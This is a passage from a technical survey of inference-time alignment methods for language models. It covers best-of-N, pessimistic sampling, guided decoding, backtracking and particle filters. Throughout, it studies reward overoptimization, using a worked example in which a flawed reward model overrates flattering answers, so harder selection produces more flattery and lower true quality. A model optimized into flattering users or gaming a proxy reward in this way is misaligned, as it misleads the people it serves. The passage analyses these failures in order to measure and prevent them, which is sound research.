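where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ get no probability. Above λ the weight grows linearly with the score, as in the Rényi-penalized solution of Zhang and colleagues at α = 2. The algorithm has four steps:

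1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max((r − λ)/β, 0) averages 1 over these responses. The average falls as λ rises, so one pass through the sorted scores is enough.
3. Compute M = (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible score. No response can have a weight above M.
4. Go through a second batch of N base responses, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted. If the whole batch fails, return one more base response.

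In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch in step 4 and fell back on best-of-N when the algorithm accepted nothing.

In the business-plan example at β = 0.42, λ is 0 and the weights are 0 for the vague answer, 2.4 for the critique and 4.8 for flattery. The target is therefore 90% critiques and 10% flattery. The algorithm needs about five draws on average to accept a response, and increasing N to a million would leave the true reward at 0.90. With best-of-N, the true reward peaks at 0.84 when N = 7, then falls to 0.13 at N = 100 and almost to zero at N = 1,000. With the exponential tilt, it is at most 0.63 for any β.

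The guarantee compares the target π with a benchmark of coverage C. Let C_π be the coverage of π itself. Because π maximizes the penalized proxy reward, the benchmark's proxy reward can exceed that of π by at most (β/2)(C − C_π). Converting proxy reward into true reward costs at most ε√C for the benchmark and ε√C_π for π. The shortfall is therefore at most

ε√C + βC/2 + (ε√C_π − βC_π/2).

The expression in brackets is at most ε²/(2β) for any C_π. Errors may be larger for a target far from the base model, but the penalty grows faster than the errors can. With β = ε/√C, the total is at most 2ε√C, which matches the best possible rate up to a constant. For C = 10, this bound is 0.06 at ε = 0.01 and 0.19 at ε = 0.03.

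N does not appear in this bound. It affects only how accurately the algorithm samples from π, and drawing more responses than accurate sampling requires does not weaken the guarantee. The true reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level once N is large enough.

This protection takes more computation. The algorithm needs about R/β draws times a logarithmic factor, or about 3,300 for C = 10 and ε = 0.01 with constants set to 1, compared with 440 for best-of-N. Some of the extra computation is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that any method that achieves the best possible rate needs at least about 1/ε draws. Sampling an exponential target in the same way would take far more computation, because its weights can reach exp(R/β), or about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1, compared with roughly 10 for the linear target.

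The operator also has to choose β, and too small a value brings overoptimization back. In the business-plan example, the true reward is 0.57 at β = 0.05 and zero at β = 0.02, where only flattering responses remain. The recipe β = ε/√C gives β = 0.17 and a true reward of 0.84, far above the guaranteed minimum of 0.08.

### Results on mathematics problems

To test the algorithm, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt from several small language models and repeatedly drew subsets of N responses from these. The table shows the percentage change from the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for two base models at N = 8,192. Standard errors are about 1 for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B.

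| Reward model (parameters) | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made both base models perform worse than no steering, while pessimism left Phi-3-Mini's performance about the same and slightly improved Mistral-7B's. With the two strongest reward models, the methods performed about equally on Phi-3-Mini. On Mistral-7B with ArmoRM, pessimism improved performance by a sixth less than best-of-N did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too conservative when the reward model is reliable.

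The comparison also favours pessimism, because they report it at its best β but fix best-of-N at 8,192 samples. They found that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, so the main benefit of pessimism is protection against a badly chosen N.

Many of the differences across Huang and colleagues' tasks were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. C and C∞ are then equal for the benchmark of correct answers, and best-of-N should be close to optimal. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage under finer grading, for instance if the correctness of a proof counted as well as the final answer.

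That explanation works better for a well-chosen N than for N = 8,192, where the ε√N term should still hurt performance if the reward model's errors are badly placed. The strong reward models may simply have had few such errors. On one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, no wrong answer scored as high under ArmoRM as the best correct answer, so more samples could only help. Small test sets also help explain the lack of significance. Their college mathematics and chemistry test had only about 200 questions, with standard errors of around 5 or 6 percent for Phi-3-Mini.

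### Softening the choice

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies how the random choice in soft best-of-N changes the effect of reward errors. A revised version (2026) derives the method's exp(r/β) weighting as the way of choosing among the N candidates that maximizes the expected score plus β times the entropy of the choice. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over several candidates. As β goes to zero, the method becomes best-of-N, and as β grows, it returns to the base model.

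If scores range from 0 to R, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))).

The divergence is at most the smaller of log N and R/β, so β limits it however many responses the operator draws. That limit can still be too high to keep the true reward from falling. In the business-plan example with β = 0.25, the true reward under soft best-of-N falls from 0.79 at N = 10 to 0.26 at N = 1,000, while under best-of-N it falls from 0.81 to almost zero. Softening lowers the true reward only slightly when N is well chosen and raises it when N is too large, but at this β it does not prevent the decline. With β = 0.5, the true reward settles at 0.62 as N grows, which is above the base model's 0.38 but below the 0.84 of best-of-7.

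Aminian and colleagues also bound the shortfall from the best possible response. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

e(β)·(√C_r + √C_*) + √(2·log(1 + (C_r − 1)/N)) + β·log C_*.

Here C_r is one over the base model's probability of the responses that the reward model scores highest, and C_* is the same quantity for the responses with the highest true reward. The error e(β) lies between the root-mean-square error, which it approaches for large β, and the largest error on any response, which it approaches as β goes to zero. A small β reduces the last term because the method favors high-scoring responses more strongly, but it increases the first because the largest errors dominate. An intermediate β is best if the reward model is wrong, and best-of-N is preferable if it is right.

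The bound is more useful for this trade-off than for setting β. If the response that the reward model scores highest has a base probability of one in a trillion, √C_r is a million, and the bound is informative only if the error is less than a millionth. Aminian and colleagues also compare upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the shortfall for soft best-of-N than for best-of-N would not prove that soft best-of-N performs better.

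Their experiment is consistent with this. They used a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and had a language model judge the true quality of the answers. Quality fell at large N with a weak reward model, and softening reduced the fall. There was no comparable fall with a strong reward model.

Aminian and colleagues replace raw scores with percentiles in the revised version. A proxy that ranks every response correctly then has zero error even if its scale is distorted, as it should, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. In soft best-of-N, switching to percentiles also changes the method itself. A response with an extreme raw score can get nearly all the probability, and percentiles remove the extra weight it gets for outscoring the others by a wide margin.

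### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the parameter value at which overoptimization begins. The parameter can be N, the β of soft best-of-N, or the parameter of best-of-Poisson, which they introduce to control the strength of selection more finely.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. Unlike N, μ can take any value. This matters most for weak steering, since going from N = 1 to N = 2 already moves the model by up to 0.19 nats. The weight of a response at percentile u is

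(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)),

which is close to an exponential tilt of the percentile. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that when the two distributions have the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

They conclude that best-of-Poisson is a practical substitute for the tilted target and an approximation to RLHF. This is true when the reward is measured in percentiles, but RLHF normally uses raw scores, which can produce a very different target. Best-of-Poisson never gives a response more than μ + 1 times its base probability, whereas a raw exponential tilt has no such limit. In the 1-in-1,000 example, that difference allowed best-of-N to reach three times the true reward of the exponential tilt.

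Khalaf and colleagues locate the threshold with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of responses that have both proxy scores and true rewards. The true rewards come from a stronger judge or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the parameter value at which the true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, this is the N at which the true reward and log u, where u is the percentile, are uncorrelated among the selected responses.

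A small increase in N moves probability from responses below percentile exp(−1/N) to responses above it. At N = 100 this threshold is the 99th percentile, so a further increase helps only if the top 1% of responses are better, on a weighted average, than the others that best-of-100 selects. A calibration set of 1,000 labelled responses contains only about ten from the top 1%, so the estimate becomes unreliable where overoptimization is most likely. The algorithm also assumes that the true reward has a single peak, and if there are several it may choose the wrong one.

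Khalaf and colleagues tested the three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an established reward model in place of human judgment as the true reward. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from that model, and added 25% label noise in half of the conditions. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where overoptimization occurred, they found values of N and μ at which the true reward peaked, and soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β reached the peak without the later decline. In other runs, steering by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the base model did best without steering.

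## Guiding a single response step by step

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model at every step, rather than only on complete responses as best-of-N does, so it can drop a bad continuation immediately. Suppose a response has 50 steps, the base model gets each one wrong a third of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The base model then succeeds about once in 640 million attempts, which makes best-of-N impractical. A decoder that recognizes each wrong step as it appears and redraws it needs an average of 1.5 draws per step, or 75 in total.

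Rohatgi and colleagues explain the saving through action-level coverage, the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's for any single next step. In this example it is 1.5, while the ratio for whole responses is 1.5 to the power of 50. The decoder gets this saving only if it can score unfinished text.

### What each method computes

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steered text towards an attribute such as formality. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token is proportional to

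p(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far plus token).

The base model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. Yang and Klein trained the classifier on every prefix of each training text, labelled by whether the finished text had the attribute. It therefore predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, rather than whether the text so far has it. In one test, the task was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The method succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model.

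In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced the classifier with a learned estimate V of the expected reward and multiplied each token's probability by exp(λV). They trained V either to predict the final rewards of the base model's own completions or to match, at each prefix, the average of V one token later.

The tilted target requires the expected value of exp(r/β), so even a perfect estimate of the expected reward would not produce it. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky opening with the same expected score, if the base model chose each half the time, controlled decoding would too, but the risky opening would have a 79% probability under the tilted target at β = 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues derive their rule from an objective that penalizes divergence one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-response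 objective used in RLHF.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of training a new scorer. Its greedy search takes the base model's ten most likely tokens, adds w times the reward of the extended text to each token's log probability, and keeps the token with the highest total. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the average reward by about 20% over ordinary greedy decoding. At larger w the average reward fell again, although the same reward model guided the search and scored the results. This is not reward overoptimization, because the proxy reward went down. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w makes the search favour short-term rewards over the quality of the finished text.

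Blockwise selection applies best-of-N to one block of the response at a time. The base model writes N continuations of, say, 32 tokens, a prefix scorer picks the best one, and the model continues from it. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50.

| Method | Score for unfinished text | Choice of next step | Scoring work |
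| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE | Probability that the finished text has the attribute | Random, by reweighted probability | 200 candidates per token |
| Controlled decoding, by token | Learned expected reward | Random, by reweighted probability | One scorer call per token |
| Controlled decoding, by block | Learned expected reward | Highest score | N scores per block |
| ARGS (greedy) | Ordinary reward model | Highest combined score | About 10 reward-model calls per token |

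Blockwise selection also optimizes harder than best-of-N with the same N. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block achieved a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on responses of up to 256 tokens. Each selection can make a block up to four times as likely, so 16 selections can make a response up to 4.3 billion times as likely, compared with at most 16 times for best-of-16. The upper bound on the KL divergence is 10.2 nats for blockwise selection and 1.8 nats for best-of-16. If the prefix scorer has learned the reward model's mistakes, blockwise selection can therefore amplify them far more than best-of-16 can.

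The advantage over best-of-N was smaller for harder rewards. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection clearly beat token-by-token control but did not match best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Their prefix scorers identified the response people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model.

### A two-step example

Local reweighting is exact if the score is the true value function. Suppose each response has an opening and an ending, each with two equally likely options, and the target multiplies the base probability by the reward. Opening A leads to a reward of 0.8 or 0.4, so its true value is the average, 0.6. Opening B leads to 0.3 or 0.1, so its true value is 0.2.

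| Response | Reward | Base model | Target | Guided, openings scored 0.6 and 0.2 | Guided, both openings scored 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, better ending | 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| A, worse ending | 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| B, better ending | 0.3 | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% |
| B, worse ending | 0.1 | 25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Mean reward | | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

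With correct scores, the decoder chooses A 75% of the time. It then chooses A's better ending two times out of three, which gives the required 50%.

The same result holds for any number of steps. The value of a prefix is the average value one step later, so each step multiplies the base probability by V(new text)/V(old text). Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave p(y)·r(y)/Z.

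When the score V̂ is incorrect, the cancellation fails. Each prefix multiplies the response's probability by an unwanted factor, V̂(prefix) divided by the average of V̂ one step later. When both openings score 0.4, this factor is 0.4/0.6 for A and 0.4/0.2 for B. Responses that start with A are therefore two-thirds as common as they should be, and those that start with B are twice as common.

Correct final rewards cannot undo this, because the second step only compares endings of the opening already chosen. If the scores were swapped, to 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the mean reward would be 0.35, lower than without steering.

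### Reward models that have only seen finished responses

Standard preference training compares only finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way can minimize its loss while giving partial responses arbitrary scores. In their extreme case, every partial response scores zero, so guided decoding behaves like the base model until the last token. A real network may still generalize sensibly from finished to partial responses, but the training objective does not ensure it.

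To fix this, they also train on fragments, treating the start of a preferred response as better than the start of the rejected one. A fragment's score then reflects how often responses in the dataset that begin with it are preferred. This score still differs from the value function, which averages over the base model's own completions.

Rashid and colleagues evaluated the results with a separate reward model:

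| Task | ARGS | Trained on fragments | Best-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

The standard errors are about 0.2 for summaries and 0.1 for UltraFeedback. Training on fragments helped on both tasks, but best-of-10 did much better on UltraFeedback. Best-of-10 adds 900% to the computation, while scoring ten candidate tokens at each step with a reward model one-twentieth the size of the base model adds about 47%.

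*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains a prefix's score to equal the reward of its best possible completion. This suits a search for the single highest-scoring response, but the base model may almost never write that completion. It also makes errors in the reward model more harmful, since one overrated completion gives the prefix a high score, however unlikely that completion is.

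### How small errors add up

Zhu and Lu treat guided decoding as a particle filter with one particle and bound its error separately from that of filters with many particles. With a Bellman error of ε, V̂ at every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of its average one step later. After T steps, the total variation distance between the decoder's output distribution and the target is at most 2Tε.

The proof adds up the errors from all the steps. At each step, the mismatch between the score and its average one step later adds at most 2ε to the distance. Errors from earlier steps carry over but do not grow, because applying the same random step to two distributions cannot move them further apart.

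For T = 200, the bound is 0.4 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.005 it is 2, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Zhu and Lu conclude that guidance becomes too weak to help once ε exceeds 1/(2T), but this does not follow from an upper bound. For example, if the scores are 10% too high at every odd step and otherwise correct, the Bellman error is 0.1 and the bound at T = 200 is 40. The decoder still samples exactly from the target, because the relative error is the same for all candidates at a given step.

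Other errors do accumulate. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target excludes *c*. If the score is 10% too high whenever the text ends in *a*, the decoder writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target is then about 0.26 for responses of 200 letters and 0.71 for responses of 2,000. Every response still avoids *c*, so the error changes the mix of responses without lowering the reward.

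In the second example, a score that is always within a factor of two of the truth gives no guidance. Each step adds a 0 or a 1, the target favours 1s, and the score accounts for each digit one step late. At each step, 0 and 1 therefore get the same score, and the decoder chooses 1 half the time instead of the target's 73%. The next score reflects whether the last digit was a good choice, but a decoder that only moves forward can no longer change it.

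### Accepting or rejecting whole responses

A Metropolis–Hastings step corrects guided decoding by comparing complete responses. The decoder writes one response and then another, and the new one replaces the old one with probability

min(1, [r(new)/w(new)] / [r(old)/w(old)]).

Here w is the response's probability under guided decoding divided by its probability under the base model. A high r/w means that the decoder generates the response too rarely.

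In the two-step example where both openings are scored 0.4, a response with opening A always replaces one with opening B, while the reverse happens only a third of the time. The share of responses with opening A rises from 50% to 67% after one round and 72% after two, approaching the correct 75%.

To calculate w, the algorithm needs the average score of all possible next steps. If a step is a whole sentence, the algorithm has to estimate this average from a pool of candidates. Zhu and Lu prove that about T² candidates per step are enough if the Bellman error is at most of order 1/T. The total computation is then about L·T³ up to logarithmic factors, where L is an upper limit on how much the score can change in one step. For T = 200, T³ is 8 million, while a single unsteered response takes 200 steps. If the steps are tokens and the scorer rates the whole vocabulary in one call, the algorithm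 can compute the average exactly without a pool.

Greater accuracy takes few extra rounds, since the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. But if the Bellman error does not shrink as T grows, the bound on computation becomes exponential in T. Zhu and Lu did not test the algorithm experimentally.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) introduces QAlign, which also moves through a chain of responses but needs only a reward model. In the paper's experiments, QAlign beat best-of-N when the reward models were imperfect. It also beat models fine-tuned directly on preference data, even when those models were allowed as much computation at generation time.

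### Backtracking

At each point, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, either adds a step, with weight p(step) × V̂(extended text), or deletes the last one, with weight V̂(current text). If a prefix scored well but its continuations do not, VGB will probably delete the prefix's last step. In the two-step example with both openings scored 0.4, it deletes A 40% of the time and B 67% of the time.

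The possible texts form a tree in which each link connects a text to a one-step extension. Each link's weight is the extension's base probability times its score. At each step, VGB picks one of the current text's links with probability proportional to its weight, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of that text's links. A finished response y has only one link, with weight p(y)·r(y). Wrong scores for unfinished text therefore change how long the process takes, but not the long-run proportions of finished responses.

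VGB's main guarantee requires final rewards to be exact and the score at every prefix to be within a constant factor of the true value. Unlike the Metropolis–Hastings guarantee, it does not require greater accuracy for longer responses. A factor of two is enough, so VGB can handle the delayed score above. Each run takes about T² steps and may stop at an unfinished response, so a complete response takes about T³ steps. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the process stay longer at finished responses would reduce this to about T². Golowich and colleagues note that VGB must take these steps one after another, whereas a particle filter can extend its particles in parallel.

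For a learned score that is accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on how far VGB's probabilities fall below the target's after about T⁵ steps, for most responses typical of the target. The limit is loose. At T = 200, with an average error factor of two, the theorem allows 10% of the target's responses to be more than 384,000 times less likely under VGB than under the target.

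The experiments used small tasks with pass-or-fail rules, so they did not test for reward overoptimization. On the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the target than guided decoding, and its advantage grew with T. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for guided decoding, with standard errors of 7 to 8. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the test cases and on the number of distinct cases. In a third task, the model wrote sentences without the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent. These gains mostly required extra computation.

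To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished response, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. In the two-step example, this shortcut would choose opening A 64% of the time, which is closer to the correct 75% than guided decoding's 50%.

### When the final reward is wrong

Neither repair can correct a wrong final reward. Metropolis–Hastings uses that reward to accept or reject responses, and VGB uses it to weight them, so both converge to the target built from that reward.

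Either repair can even make the outputs worse. Suppose the reward model in the two-step example gives B's worse ending a score of 1.5 instead of 0.1, while the openings keep their correct scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Guided decoding still chooses A 75% of the time, and its mean true reward is 0.53. After either repair, the overrated response makes up half of the outputs, and the mean true reward falls to 0.35, below the base model's 0.40. The opening scores had steered the decoder away from the overrated response, and both repairs undo this by correcting for those scores. An operator should therefore check the reward model's scores on finished responses before applying either repair.

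## Running a particle filter over partial responses

Guided decoding works on a single response, so it has nothing to fall back on after a bad step. A particle filter writes N responses side by side and can replace one that goes wrong with a copy of a better one. All N particles start from the prompt, and the filter repeats three operations until the responses are complete:

1. Extend each particle by one step drawn from a proposal distribution q.
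2. Weight each particle by [p(step | prefix) / q(step | prefix)] × [V̂(new prefix) / V̂(old prefix)].
3. Resample by drawing N particles from the current N with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight.

At the last step, the filter replaces V̂ with the final reward, or with exp(r/β) for an exponential target. It then returns one particle, drawn with probability proportional to its weight, instead of resampling again.

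The first ratio in the weight corrects for the proposal and equals 1 if q is the base model. The second measures how much the latest step changed the prefix's intermediate score. As N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted target even if the intermediate scores are poor, but poor scores increase the number of particles needed.

### One round with four particles

Suppose the base model has just extended four particles that previously had equal scores. Their new scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.

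| Particle | New score | Share of weight | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing | Share if scores are squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 9% | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 24% | 0.28 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 52% | 0.07 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 66% | 0.03 |

The effective sample size (ESS) is 1/(0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 3.1, so the four uneven weights are worth about three equal ones. Squaring the scores lowers the ESS to 2.1. Halving β, which strengthens the steering, squares exp(r/β) and so has the same effect on the weights of finished responses.

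With independent draws, even the best particle disappears 9% of the time. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these chance losses with systematic resampling. This method lays the four shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point below 0.25, and takes the particles at that point and at three further points spaced 0.25 apart. Each particle's expected number of copies stays the same, but A and B now always survive, along with exactly one of C and D.

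Suppose the survivors are two copies of A, which scored 0.9, one of B, which scored 0.6, and one of C, which scored 0.3. After the next step, the copies of A score 0.9 and 0.45, while B and C both score 0.6. Dividing the new scores by the old ones gives weights of 1 and 0.5 for the copies of A, 1 for B and 2 for C. C now has the largest weight, although a copy of A still has the highest score. A's earlier score already gave it an extra copy, and dividing by that score keeps the filter from counting it twice.

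### Settings that change the outcome

The operator first chooses how long each step is. Short steps require more calls to the scorer, and a single token rarely helps much in predicting how a response will end. Long steps make the weights more uneven. If the target and the base model can differ by a factor of 1.5 on each line, they can differ by a factor of about 58 on a ten-line step.

The simplest proposal is the base model. Lowering its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, changes the proposal. If the operator then leaves p/q out of the weight, the target is built on the sharpened model instead of the base model. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Sampling for Quality* so that the weights depend only on the reward.

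Any positive function of the prefix can serve as the score without changing the final target, but a score of zero removes a prefix permanently. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore allows a zero only if every completion of the prefix would also score zero.

Some filters weight by the current score in every round without dividing by the old one. *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, a blog post about making a small story-writing model produce sad stories, weights each particle by the exponential of its current sadness score. The resulting target rewards the sum of the scores along the way, so a story that is sad throughout beats one that only ends sadly. That may suit a style, but it is risky for reasoning, where a correct solution can look unpromising for a while. Suppose one prefix scores 0.4 and another 0.6 for ten rounds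 in a row:

| Weight in each round | Lower-scoring prefix's total weight relative to the other |
| --- | --- |
| New score divided by old score | 67% |
| exp(current score) | 14% |
| Current score | 2% |

With the ratio, the lower-scoring prefix pays for the gap only once.

The operator can resample in every round or only when the ESS falls below a threshold. With a threshold of N/2, neither version of the four-particle example would trigger resampling, since their ESS values, 3.1 and 2.1, are both above 2. Between resampling steps, each particle's weights from successive rounds are multiplied together. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from both rules in a test with a small story model.

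### Returning a random particle or the best one

A particle drawn by weight is approximately a sample from the tilted target. Many applications instead return the finished particle with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, except that the N candidates come from the target, where high-scoring responses are already more common than under the base model. This selection therefore optimizes the proxy reward a second time, and β no longer limits how far the output moves from the base model.

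The business-plan example shows the damage this can do. At β = 0.5, the target puts 13% of its probability on vague answers, 62% on useful critiques and 24% on flattery, which the reward model overrates. The table gives the true reward if the particles are independent samples from this target.

| N | Random particle | Highest-scoring particle | Ordinary best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
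| 4 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With 32 particles, at least one is almost certain to be flattery, and the final selection picks it. Ordinary best-of-32 does better because only 2% of base responses are flattery, so slightly more than half of its batches contain none. Real particles share ancestors and are less varied than independent samples, which would weaken the effect somewhat. Picking the best particle is sensible if the final score is trustworthy, for example because a program checks the answer.

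### Best-of-N and guided decoding as special cases

Without resampling, the filter becomes sequential importance sampling. Each particle develops independently, and its weights multiply from round to round. The intermediate scores cancel in this product, so a learned scorer for unfinished text has no effect on the final weights and can be left out. With the base model as proposal, each particle's total weight is proportional to exp(r/β). Drawing one particle with probability proportional to its weight is then exactly soft best-of-N, which approaches ordinary best-of-N for very small β.

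With a single particle, resampling does nothing, because there is only one particle to draw. If the proposal is the base model, the filter simply returns a base response. Guided decoding corresponds to one particle with the locally optimal proposal, which chooses each next step with probability proportional to p(step | prefix) × V̂(new prefix). The particle's weight is then

(average of V̂ one step later) / V̂(old prefix),

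with the average taken under the base model. This weight is the same whichever step the proposal picks. It measures how far the old score was off, and guided decoding ignores it because it has no other particle to compare with.

Adding particles makes use of that information. In the earlier two-step example, opening A should score 0.6 and opening B 0.2, but the scorer gives both 0.4. Guided decoding therefore picks A half the time, while A's probability under the target is 75%. At the second step, a particle that began with A gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and one that began with B gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Drawing particles in proportion to these weights raises the share of A to 62.5% with two particles, 69% with four and almost 75% with many. Zhu and Lu prove that one-particle guidance without a correction cannot in general reach arbitrary accuracy if the scores are imperfect, so the operator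 needs either more particles or a correction such as Metropolis–Hastings.

### Twist functions

In the literature on particle filters, the score for a prefix is called a twist function because it twists the base model's distribution over prefixes towards the target. The best twist, which equals the value function up to a constant, makes this distribution match that of the prefixes of responses drawn from the target. Earlier filters for language models used scores that accounted for at most a few steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the effect of a final score on every prefix.

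Zhao and colleagues train the twist with contrastive twist learning, which minimizes the KL divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to the twisted model's, summed over all prefix lengths. Each update raises the twist on prefixes of target samples and lowers it on prefixes that are likely under the current twisted model. If exact target samples are too rare to collect, the particle filter supplies approximate ones, weighted by the true final score. They chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalizes a twist that gives almost no weight to prefixes that are likely under the target. They hoped this would keep the filter from pruning good responses early.

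They compared it with three other ways to learn a twist. Soft reinforcement learning makes each prefix's score consistent with the scores one step later. SIXO trains a classifier to tell target prefixes from base-model prefixes. FUDGE predicts the final outcome of the base model's own completions. The table shows how far each one-particle decoder was from the target, in nats, on two tasks: toxic stories from a small story model and one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, changes the model's weights instead of learning a twist.

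| Method | Stories, KL(output‖target) | Stories, KL(target‖output) | Reviews, KL(output‖target) | Reviews, KL(target‖output) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Soft reinforcement learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Contrastive learning did best among the twists on both tasks. On a third task, writing the 15 tokens that lead up to a given ending, SIXO came slightly closer to the target than contrastive learning did, and a method that trained the model's weights on exact target samples came closest.

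A harder version of the story task accepted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by drawing from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none, even with about 2,000 samples. Adding resampling with learned twists gave nearly exact samples once there were enough particles, and putting the twists into the proposal did so with far fewer. With that proposal, resampling made no visible difference because the proposal already used the information in the twists. However, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that generating each step from such a proposal requires a pass through the twist network as well as the base model.

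Zhao and colleagues also found a way to measure sampling error. The product of the average weights from every round estimates the constant Z. Over many runs, the average logarithm of this estimate is at most log Z. If the particles instead include one exact target sample, and at least one copy of it is kept at every resampling, the average is at least log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences between output and target in both directions. For instance, a gap of 0.04 nats means that the total variation distance is at most 0.1. If the outputs are bad even though the gap is small, the problem is in the target. The test requires an exact target sample, which is hard to get when the target is far from the base model.

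Later work has tried to avoid training a twist. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate it during generation by sampling several continuations of a prefix and averaging their rewards. To save computation, they run a filter that does not look ahead and use the estimate only to decide whether to rewrite low-scoring duplicates. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method solved 87.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 78.4% of those in MATH500, beating GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on both. The filter and the rewriting step have different target distributions, so the method is better understood as a search heuristic than an accurate sampler. Estimates from a few continuations are also rough for pass-or-fail tasks. If a prefix has a 10% chance of success, all four continuations will fail 66% of the time.

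### Particle filtering compared with search

In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) applied particle filtering to mathematics with an off-the-shelf process reward model (PRM), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In each round, they extended every particle with the base model, then resampled the particles in proportion to the exponential of their current PRM scores. Finally, they scored the finished answers with an outcome reward model and returned the highest-scoring one.

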